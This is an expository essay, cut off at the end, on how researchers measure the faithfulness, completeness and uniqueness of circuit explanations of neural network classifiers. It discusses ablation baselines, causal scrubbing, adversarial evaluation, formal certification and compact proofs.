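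Leo Gao, lead author on the sparse transformer work, replied a few days later in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, arguing that the field had made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He also thinks that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell which explanation is right when outside evidence fits several. The neuron that might detect dogs' heads, snouts or fur is a small example.

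A commenter on *An ambitious vision for interpretability* objected that AI systems absorb so much detail from the world that no person could hold all of it in mind. This is essentially Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons. The commenter also considered the weaker goal of a person being able to answer any specific question about the system, given plenty of time. An explanation as long as the Linux kernel could meet that goal, which seems the right one for InceptionV1.

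Nanda's case is strongest for the large language models that companies deploy. They change every few months, so an explanation that arrives years later is of little use for safety. InceptionV1 hasn't changed since 2014, and the reason to explain it is to find out whether a complete explanation is possible. A team that judged projects by their immediate usefulness would probably never start on it. Gao's approach suits such a project better, but sparse training alone would produce a different classifier, and explaining that one wouldn't explain InceptionV1. Bridges could connect the sparse network to InceptionV1, but Gao and colleagues tested them only on four-layer language models.

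## How is the accuracy of a partial explanation measured?

When researchers have explained only part of a classifier, they need to know how much of its behaviour that part accounts for. They usually test this by letting the explained part work normally, replacing the activations everywhere else, and comparing the result with the original network. This gives a faithfulness score, such as the 94.1% that Kim and colleagues reported for circuits in a vision transformer. The same circuit can score 80% or 95% depending on how the researchers set up the test.

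A circuit is *faithful* if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. It is *complete* if it includes everything that contributes to that behaviour, so that the network fails without it. It is *minimal* if it has no unnecessary parts. Suppose a network can recognise huskies from either the face or the fur, using a separate route for each. The face route alone is faithful but incomplete, because a network without it still recognises huskies by their fur. The two routes together are complete but not minimal. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore tend to miss backup routes, which an explanation of the whole network has to include.

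### The share of the loss recovered

A common score uses the loss. For one photograph, a classifier's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives the correct label, and researchers average this over many photographs. They need the loss of the original model, the loss with only the circuit working, and the loss with the circuit ablated as well:

```
score = (ablated loss − circuit loss) / (ablated loss − model loss)

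model loss 1.0, circuit loss 1.3

ablated loss 7.0:   (7.0 − 1.3) / (7.0 − 1.0)  =  5.7 / 6.0  =  95%
ablated loss 2.5:   (2.5 − 1.3) / (2.5 − 1.0)  =  1.2 / 1.5  =  80%
```

The two results differ only in their baseline. A classifier that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9, so an ablated loss of 7.0 means that the ablation destroyed nearly all of the network's information about the image. With an ablated loss of 2.5, much of that information survived, so the circuit gets a lower score for restoring the rest.

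In both cases, the circuit's loss is 0.3 higher than the model's. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label falls from 37% to 27%, which is a large drop for an explanation that scores 95%. The baseline can be worse than guessing. If the ablated network typically gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, its loss is 13.8 and the same circuit scores 97.7%. Readers can check for this only if a paper reports the losses of the model, the circuit and the ablated network as well as the percentage.

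### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Researchers must replace each activation outside the circuit with some number. Zero is the simplest choice, but a neuron may never output zero in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a small language model that answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. This looks like good evidence that the selected neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

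But when Yavuz set the same neurons to their average values, or to their values from other questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size and varying by about 0.12 between questions. The rest of the model apparently depended on this constant, so removing it did damage even though it carried no detectable information about any particular city. Christiano had the same worry about the curve swap test, which used zeroed neurons as its baseline.

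*Mean ablation* replaces each activation with its average over many inputs, which preserves such constants. However, the average may be a value the activation never takes. If a curve detector outputs 10 at one position in 20 and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.5. Mean ablation then acts as if there were a faint curve at every position of the image, a pattern that no photograph would produce.

*Resampling ablation* replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input. The neuron really produces such values, but they can be misleading, for example by signalling a strong curve where the photograph shows blank sky. Resampling might therefore do more harm than averaging. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested a well-known language-model circuit and found systematically lower scores with resampling, though the difference was statistically significant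 only when the researchers ablated whole components rather than individual connections.

The recovered-loss score depends on which values replace the activations outside the circuit. These values affect both the circuit's loss and the baseline loss. A harsher ablation raises both, so the score can rise or fall.

The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit an automated search finds. ACDC, a widely used search method, removes each connection in a network whose removal barely changes the output. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the language model GPT-2 with the same task and threshold but different replacement values. With values from altered sentences, the circuits had an average of 353 connections and were 90.75% accurate. With zeros, they had 2,195 connections and were 87.5% accurate, so the task appeared to need about six times as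 much of the network.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the circuit. A search may select one connection from a component that has 50, but many tests then leave all 50 intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with keeping only the selected connections. Keeping all of a component's connections inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so in the worst case nearly all of a circuit's apparent success came from connections the search had not selected.

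### One circuit for each of AlexNet's categories

Automated searches have found very small circuits in image classifiers. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, presented at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) used an algorithm to find a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. The algorithm ranked the network's connections by their contribution to the category's output, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

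The 85% is a share of the full network's score on a new metric called circuit substitution accuracy. If the full network scored 50%, a circuit would need 42.5% to reach that share. The score rose as the algorithm began to prune, and peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's score with 13.3% of the connections left. If the metric can't exceed 100%, the full network must have scored at most 53% on a category with that result.

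In a second study, *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep them in balance. They also changed how the algorithm divides the pruning among layers. The resulting circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network.

A circuit that is more accurate than the full network is a doubtful explanation of it, even if it might be a useful classifier, because it doesn't make all of the network's mistakes. Andrade and colleagues (2025) suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. A circuit for a single category has fewer competing pathways, so it can do better than the network on that category, but its score then measures performance on an easier task.

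### Vision transformers and single concepts

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to vision transformers. Their circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model labelled correctly and paired each with a copy in which a program had replaced the object with plausible background. Connections inside the circuit carry activations from the original photograph, and the others carry activations from the copy. The search removes a connection if doing so barely lowers the score for the correct class.

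On a supervised transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the target class. Gradient-based methods needed about ten times as many, and randomly chosen connections did much worse. However, the other connections were still active and carried everything about the image except the object, including the grass and sky around a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design so that the search would ignore misleading links between objects and their backgrounds. That makes sense for studying how the model recognises objects, but if the model identifies zebras partly by the savannah, the circuit omits that.

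In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) looked for circuits that each represent a single concept in one photograph. Their method starts from neurons whose activation on that photograph is in the top 1% across all images. It zeroes one of these neurons and finds the neurons in the next layer whose activation drops unusually far. It adds a neuron from this group to the circuit only if the photographs that activate it most overlap enough with those that most activate the zeroed neuron. It then repeats these steps from each neuron it added. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

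Kwon and colleagues tested their circuits by zeroing every neuron in them on 100 ImageNet photographs. In ResNet-50, this lowered the average class score (before softmax) from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and zeroing neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. Across four convolutional networks, the average drop was 8.6 for the circuits and 2.35 for random neurons.

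These results show that the circuits matter, but not that they could perform the task alone, which faithfulness requires. The comparison with random neurons is also biased toward the circuits, because the method starts from the most active neurons, and zeroing an activation of 10 changes more than zeroing one near 0. A fairer control would zero equally active neurons outside the circuits.

The study also included a survey of 33 people about the circuits, which the AlexNet studies did not. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and they rated the circuits' relevance to the photograph at 3.65 out of 5. These results suggest that the circuits make sense to people, but not that people could predict the neurons' activations, which proved much harder in the tests by Zimmermann and colleagues.

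### Why a thousand small circuits do not explain the network

A set of 1,000 circuits, one for each ImageNet class, would not necessarily explain the classifier, partly because each circuit may have been tested on only half of the task. The classifier has to give zebras a high "zebra" score and everything else a lower one. Żukowska and colleagues measured a zebra circuit's accuracy on photographs of zebras, so a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would get full marks.

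Comparing the separate circuits' scores on the same image would not necessarily reproduce the full network's labels. Suppose the full network gives a photograph a score of 9 for "husky" and 7 for "Eskimo dog", partly because evidence for a husky lowers the Eskimo dog score by 4. The Eskimo dog circuit might work very well on Eskimo dogs without that inhibitory connection, so a search could remove it. The circuit would then give the husky photograph a score of 11, which beats the 9 for "husky" and produces the wrong label. Żukowska and colleagues found that two class circuits, when combined, could distinguish their classes without further training. This is encouraging, but choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

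The combined circuits may also be nearly as large as the network. In AlexNet, Andrade and colleagues found that the circuits for individual categories kept an average of about 93% of the weights in the first layer, but only 5.2% in layer 6. The median link in layer 6 appeared in three of the 1,000 circuits. If that median counts every link in the layer, at least half of the links belong to three or more circuits, and combining all the circuits would restore at least half of the layer. Much of the reduction in size would therefore be lost when explaining all the categories together.

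Even a single circuit can be too large to understand. 6% of AlexNet's roughly 60 million parameters is 3.6 million, about half as many as InceptionV1 has in total. The vision transformer's circuits look smaller because their units are larger. Under Żukowska and colleagues' rules for drawing the graph, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has about 2,000 connections, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200. But each MLP in such a model has about 4.7 million weights, and the search doesn't remove any of them, so a circuit with 200 connections can still contain most of the model's computation inside its units.

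Researchers can use such a circuit without understanding it. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in CLIP that respond to misleading words written across a photograph. Weakening the signals along these circuits cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Changing the same number of random connections worked much less well, so the circuits evidently carry the effect of the text. Blocking that effect did not require knowing how the model reads a word.

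### Testing what a part is supposed to mean

A faithfulness score says whether a set of neurons or connections can do a job, whatever they happen to compute. Causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on the digit classifier, also tests what researchers claim the parts mean. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations someone can exchange between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. For the claim that a neuron detects curves at a certain angle, and that later layers use it only for that, a test could go like this:

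1. Sort many positions in many photographs into those with such a curve and those without, ideally without looking at the neuron's activations.
2. Choose a test photograph, say of a clock, and a position on its rim where there is a curve.
3. Pick at random another position with a curve, perhaps on the edge of a plate in another photograph, and copy the neuron's activation there into the network as it processes the clock.
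4. Do this for every position in the clock photograph. Those without a curve receive activations from other positions without a curve.
5. Repeat with many photographs, and compare the average loss with the original loss and with the loss when the copied activations come from positions chosen regardless of curves.

If later layers use the neuron only to detect whether there is a curve, exchanging one curve for another should not increase the loss. Suppose the loss is 1.00 originally, 1.04 with matched exchanges and 1.20 with random exchanges. The score is (1.20 − 1.04) / (1.20 − 1.00) = 80%. The missing 20% might be because the strength of the curve also matters. A sharp curve could produce an activation of 9 and a faint one an activation of 3, but the two are equivalent under the yes-or-no hypothesis. The analyst could add strength to the hypothesis and repeat the test.

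*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes a method for testing claims about what information each part of a model carries and how the model combines it, so the method can also work backwards through the layers. If the explanation is that a neuron detects curves by combining line detectors, the researcher replaces each line detector's activation with one from a position that has the same line. Inputs that are irrelevant under the explanation get activations from random photographs. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, this would test the long tail of small weights all at once, without anyone having to interpret each weight.

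A high score is informative only if the hypothesis permits many exchanges. For example, a hypothesis could put every position in its own class, so that each can be exchanged only with itself. Testing this hypothesis changes nothing in the network, so the score is always 100%, even though the hypothesis explains nothing.

False hypotheses can also pass because their errors cancel. If the curve neuron also responded to cats' whiskers and the network used this, scrambling the whisker signal might raise the loss by 0.5 on 100 photographs of cats, where the signal helps, and lower it by 0.5 on 100 photographs of dogs behind thin wires, where it is misleading. The average loss would stay the same and the hypothesis would score 100%, even though it is wrong about this neuron and the exchanges changed the loss on all 200 photographs. A researcher would notice the error by comparing the network's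 outputs on each photograph before and after the exchanges.

Errors can also cancel inside the network. Suppose a later neuron subtracts one edge detector's activation from another's, and red objects add 3 to both. The explanation that neither detector responds to colour would then be false. But if the researcher always copies both activations from the same photograph, either both include the extra 3 or neither does, so the difference is unaffected. Copying them from different photographs would reveal the mistake. A causal scrubbing score therefore depends on which activations the researcher exchanges together, much as a faithfulness score depends on the ablation.

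### Different circuits with equal scores

Two explanations of the same behaviour can both get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

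Méloux and colleagues then looked for logical operations that each circuit's neurons might represent. For example, a circuit could compute "A or B, but not both", or check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 across the whole network. Starting from candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them didn't identify a single explanation either. Both algorithms they tried matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

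XOR is an extreme case because, apart from some added noise, it has only four possible inputs. Far more explanations can agree on four inputs than would agree on a million photographs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A classifier with 1,000 classes might therefore have fewer explanations. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

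Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits got every answer right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, and only 11 of those appeared in every circuit.

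Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist and are active in normal use, but their completeness test casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or the second circuit works only when the search has also switched off connections that would disturb it. If the second is true, the search partly created the mechanism by choosing what to remove, and the circuit may not describe how the intact model works.

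Chen and colleagues also found a core of three connections that gave 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Someone who tested connections one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of the three mattered. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, though they did find one for each of the two sentence patterns in the task. The circuits for the whole task are thus less interchangeable than their small overlaps suggest.

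Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the variation may therefore come from connections that the search could equally well have kept or dropped. Circuits don't always transfer this well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes a case where a circuit found on one version of a task had a faithfulness of only 39% on a second version, compared with 93% for the circuit found on the second version itself.

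The vision transformer's circuits vary too, though less. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for a class's circuit with different photographs, 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. If the two circuits are the same size, each shares 75% to 89% of its connections with the other. The overlap increased with the number of photographs, so part of the disagreement is probably sampling noise. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that a search may be better understood as producing a range of plausible circuits than a single correct one.

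Researchers who find a faithful circuit for zebras should therefore call it *a* circuit rather than *the* circuit, at least until repeated searches with different ablations keep finding the same one. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any working circuit is enough for that. It matters more to an auditor who wants to rule out other routes to the same label.

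Explaining the whole network avoids part of the problem, because there is no need to choose between circuits. If InceptionV1 has two routes to "husky", a complete explanation describes both and how they interact. Méloux and colleagues point to a stricter standard of this kind, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out. More than one explanation might still meet that standard, just as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. Any two explanations that met it would have to predict the same result when someone changes one of InceptionV1's neurons.

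## How far can a partial explanation be trusted on untested images?

Suppose InceptionV1 had learned to output "toaster" for any photograph that has a small yellow square in one corner, and that one photograph in 10,000 has such a square. An explanation that omits this rule but is otherwise perfect agrees with the network on 99.99% of photographs. Someone who tests it on 1,000 random photographs has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of seeing no disagreement.

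The tester needs about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the square. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would contain about five such photographs. But real explanations also make other errors. If one agrees with the network on 95% of the images, those five are among 2,500 disagreements, and the tester has to notice what the five have in common. If none of the test photographs contains a yellow square, the tester learns nothing about the rule, however many photographs there are.

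Someone reading the weights could find a rule that the model follows without having a photograph that triggers it. But a partial explanation leaves many of the weights unexamined, so it would miss a rule that lies among them.

### Looking at the worst cases

Researchers can learn more from a sample by studying the inputs on which an explanation does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits from small language models. One completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. Another completes a sentence about a war that began in 1741 by giving a later year for its end. The third fills in the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

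For each task, they ran the circuit on 1,000 inputs and replaced the activations outside it with activations from 1,000 other inputs, giving a million combinations. They used the KL divergence to measure how far the circuit's output was from the full model's. If the model gives each next word a probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all words.

| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
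|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model is certain of the answer "Mary", a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of less than one in two million. Even the average is poor, so these figures are not a clear example of a good average hiding a few bad cases. The average is poor partly because the test was harsher than the usual one, in which the two sentences differ only in their names. In this test, the replacement activations could also come from a sentence with a different place and object.

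The Mary and John circuit's worst failures were often on sentences involving a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit took their replacement activations from the same input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit for years did much better, giving the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

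The Mary and John data set contains only eight objects, so about a quarter of its sentences mention a kiss or a necklace. The circuit could fail just as badly on other objects, and testing more sentences that use these eight would not reveal it.

The same study calculates how many samples such a test needs. In the simplest case, the test uses the largest divergence among n independent samples, which has a probability of 1 − pⁿ of reaching at least the p-th percentile of all divergences, with p written as a fraction. A 95% chance of reaching the 95th percentile takes 59 samples. The same chance of reaching the 99.99th percentile takes about 30,000, the same number as for the yellow square. Sampling can therefore put an upper limit on how often an explanation fails badly, but the rarest failures may still be worse than any in the sample.

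Analysts of image classifiers could start from a photograph and adjust its pixels to increase the disagreement between the network and the explanation, using the same approach as for adversarial examples. This search might find a rule that testing random photographs would miss. If it finds none, such a rule could still exist, because the search may have started from the wrong photographs.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

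An explanation can also match a network on familiar inputs because it includes only the parts those inputs need. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified one attention module by reducing the vectors it compares from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On bracket patterns seen in training, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

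A different simplification erred in the other direction. Forcing the attention module to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket barely changed the predictions until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the simplified model did slightly better than the original, so anyone relying on it would have expected the original to make fewer mistakes than it did.

Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise copying, such as repeating a variable name from earlier in the function. For one attention head that seems to do this copying, simplification reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always cause one.

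Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified models keep only the most strongly represented features. A later experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) supports this. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which a small network's activations varied most, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a hard one until they kept at least four directions.

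Weakly represented features are easy to lose because researchers often judge simplifications by variance. If activations vary ten times as widely along one direction as along another, the first accounts for 100/101 ≈ 99% of their combined variance. An explanation could capture that 99% and still omit a feature along the second direction that determines the label on unusual images. Sparse autoencoders carry the same risk because their training minimises squared error.

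These experiments used small transformers on text, but Friedman and colleagues cite related evidence from images. Hooker and others found that pruning vision models harms performance mostly on a subset of images, which people also tend to find harder to classify. The hand-written curve detectors could well fail in a similar way, because they ignore colour. A test set with few boundaries between equally bright colours would overstate how well they replace the originals.

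### A certificate for a small region

Instead of testing more images, researchers can try to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every image in some region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this for four small vision networks. They start from three test images of the same class and consider every image that anyone could make by changing each pixel value of one of them by at most ε. Over this whole region, they require:

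```
| network's score for the correct class − circuit's score for it |  ≤  δ
```

A circuit can match the network on the three original images and still differ from it on nearby ones. Suppose the input is one number x, the network computes 2x + ReLU(x − 0.5), and the circuit leaves out the ReLU neuron, so it computes 2x. At x = 0.4, the neuron is inactive and the outputs are identical. They stay identical if x varies by up to 0.05, because x remains below 0.5. If x can vary by 0.2, it can reach 0.6, where the outputs differ by 0.1. With a tolerance of δ = 0.05, the circuit would pass the test at 0.4 but could not be certified for the larger region.

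To check this in a real network, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two scores differ by more than δ. It does this by calculating ranges of possible values. In the example, x lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so x − 0.5 is at most 0.1, and so is the ReLU's output. Over many layers, these ranges can become much wider than the range of values that actually occur. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being active or inactive, and calculates tighter ranges for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the researchers limited this stage to 45 seconds per check.

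The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its units one at a time, generally from the last layers to the first. It removes a unit if the verifier can certify the network without it. The researchers compared the result with that of a conventional search, which decides whether to remove each unit by testing only the three images. Both searches set the removed units to zero. The networks classify MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate a number for steering an aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet).

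| Data | Units in the search | ε | Conventional circuit | Share that the verifier accepts | Certified circuit | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.010 | 12.6 units | 19.2% | 15.8 units | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 units | 46.5% | 19.2 units | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 units | 27.6% | 29.6 units | 17 minutes |
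| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 units | 9.5% | 6.8 units | 3 minutes |

The conventional search took less than a third of a second per circuit. All the certified circuits passed, but only because their search rejects any removal that would make the circuit fail. Passing required few extra units, so the conventional search had already found most of the right ones. On MNIST, a certified circuit contained about four units that the conventional one lacked and omitted about one that the conventional one included.

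For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, the certified circuit had a first-layer filter that the other circuit lacked. Among both circuits' first-layer filters, only this one responded positively to the lower part of the picture, where an adversarial alteration was concentrated. This is a plausible reason the circuit needs it, though Hadad and colleagues present the example only as an illustration.

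They also certified circuits against all the activations that the removed units could take on images near the original, instead of replacing those units with zeros or averages. On MNIST, the resulting circuits had 17 units, compared with 20 for circuits found using zeros. On CIFAR-10, with a tight tolerance of 0.1, the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

### When is a certified circuit minimal?

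Removing units one at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit. Suppose a network adds the outputs of three units, a, b and −b. The total is a, so the first unit would be enough. But removing only the second unit changes the total to a − b, and removing only the third changes it to a + b. The search therefore keeps all three units, even though removing the last two together would leave the total unchanged.

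Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give three conditions that together ensure circuits have this property. The certificate must cover changes to both the image and the replacement values, the range of images behind those values must be at least as large as the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from two such images must itself be possible.

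Even then, a different circuit might be smaller. To find out, the researchers looked for groups of units whose joint removal breaks the network's agreement with its original scores. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each such group, so the groups set a lower bound on its size. If the groups are {A} and {B, C}, for example, no faithful circuit can have fewer than two units. On the MNIST network, they tried all 6,579 groups of up to three units. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search matched the lower bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

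### The reach of the certificates

The certificates cover only near copies of the three chosen images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the MNIST limit of 0.01 is a hundredth of the range. Two people's handwritten 7s differ by almost the full range at many pixels. A new photograph of a traffic sign is also far outside the certified region, as is an existing photograph with a yellow square pasted into the corner.

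Larger regions need larger circuits. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 units, and the search took 28 minutes. For a much larger region, the circuit might be the whole network, which would make the certificate trivially true.

The criterion also limits changes only to the correct class's score, so another class could overtake it and change the circuit's label without violating the certificate. When the researchers instead required every class score on MNIST to stay within 4.0 of the original, the certified circuits had 28.1 units. Under a criterion closer to keeping the same label, the certified circuits had 12.0 units, and 73% of the conventional circuits also passed. The difference between the two methods therefore depends a good deal on what the circuit has to preserve.

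The search also leaves the CIFAR-10 network's two final layers whole. Based on the layer sizes in the study, these layers contain about 96% of the network's weights. A certified circuit of 19 filters still includes all of those weights, and certification doesn't establish what any filter detects.

Applying the method to InceptionV1 would be much harder, because exact verification of such networks is NP-hard and the ranges get looser in deeper networks. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, checking 10,000 neurons would take nearly five days, which would be acceptable, but each search would take longer on InceptionV1. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that today's verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

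### Stable circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, that the choice of units in a circuit would stay the same under small changes to the set of example images. If a researcher looks for a crocodile circuit using one set of photographs, adding, removing or replacing a few of them should not change the explanation.

Their method works with any circuit search. It repeatedly deletes a random selection of the photographs, runs the search on the rest and counts how often each unit appears in the resulting circuit. It includes a unit if the share is above a threshold τ, excludes it if the share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise makes no decision, which in practice leaves the unit out. If each photograph has a probability p of deletion, the decisions hold for up to r changes, where

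```
r  =  log(1.5 − τ) / log p,   rounded down

τ = 0.95, p = 0.9:   log(0.55) / log(0.9)  =  5.7,   so r = 5
```

A changed photograph can affect a run only if it is not deleted. With five changed photographs, all five are deleted in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the runs, so the changes have no effect on those runs. They can therefore lower a unit's share by at most 41 percentage points, from 95% to 54%, which is still a majority of the runs. With six changes, the share could drop below half. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, because the researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs.

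The method only has to run an ordinary search many times, so it works on much larger networks than the verifier does. Anani and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer, using ImageNet and four collections of unusual or degraded images. On the unusual images, the stable circuits measured up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. The certificate does not guarantee any accuracy, because a search that returned the same ten random neurons for every data set would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

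Requiring stability can even hide rare rules. If only one crocodile photograph in 10,000 activates a neuron, nearly all the random selections will lack that photograph, and the method will exclude the neuron with high confidence. In the published example, the crocodile circuit keeps neurons for teeth and drops an unstable one for birds. The resulting circuit describes a crocodile better, but it omits part of the network's computation if the network does use birds as evidence for crocodiles.

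### Proofs that use an explanation

Compact proofs come closer to a guarantee for every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations but doesn't require understanding how the network works. The researchers asked whether that understanding would allow a shorter proof.

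The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters. These findings make it possible to prove that the network is right on an input whenever it is right on certain simpler inputs, which are made from the same values and contain at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

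The guarantee is lower than the true accuracy because the researchers have to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a classifier puts the correct class ahead by 3 points on 60% of the inputs and by 1 point on the rest, and the unexplained part can change that lead by up to 2 points. The proof guarantees 60% accuracy, even if the unexplained part never causes a mistake. An ordinary ablation test of the same classifier might give a score near 100%.

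Shorter proofs rely more on this worst-case treatment. One with about 2²¹ operations guaranteed 70.2%. The same kind of proof guaranteed only 34.9% without a trick for adding up the bounds more carefully, so a low guarantee may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a bad explanation. Comparisons are more informative between proofs of the same length. In those comparisons, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

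Others have used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on a task from abstract algebra, and its more complete explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP that helps a network add numbers as on a clock face. The researchers treated the MLP's neurons as approximating an integral, which avoided evaluating the MLP on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, which faithfulness scores don't do.

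### Has this reached image classifiers?

Nobody seems to have published a compact proof for an image classifier. One obstacle is that worst-case errors add up. If ten unexplained parts each contribute an error of 0.1 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 1.0. The gap can be much larger when errors pass through several layers. Gross and colleagues replaced several weight matrices with simple approximations, each with a small error. When they assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

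*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a proof could follow automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from a single list of features. The proof limits the error one layer at a time:

```
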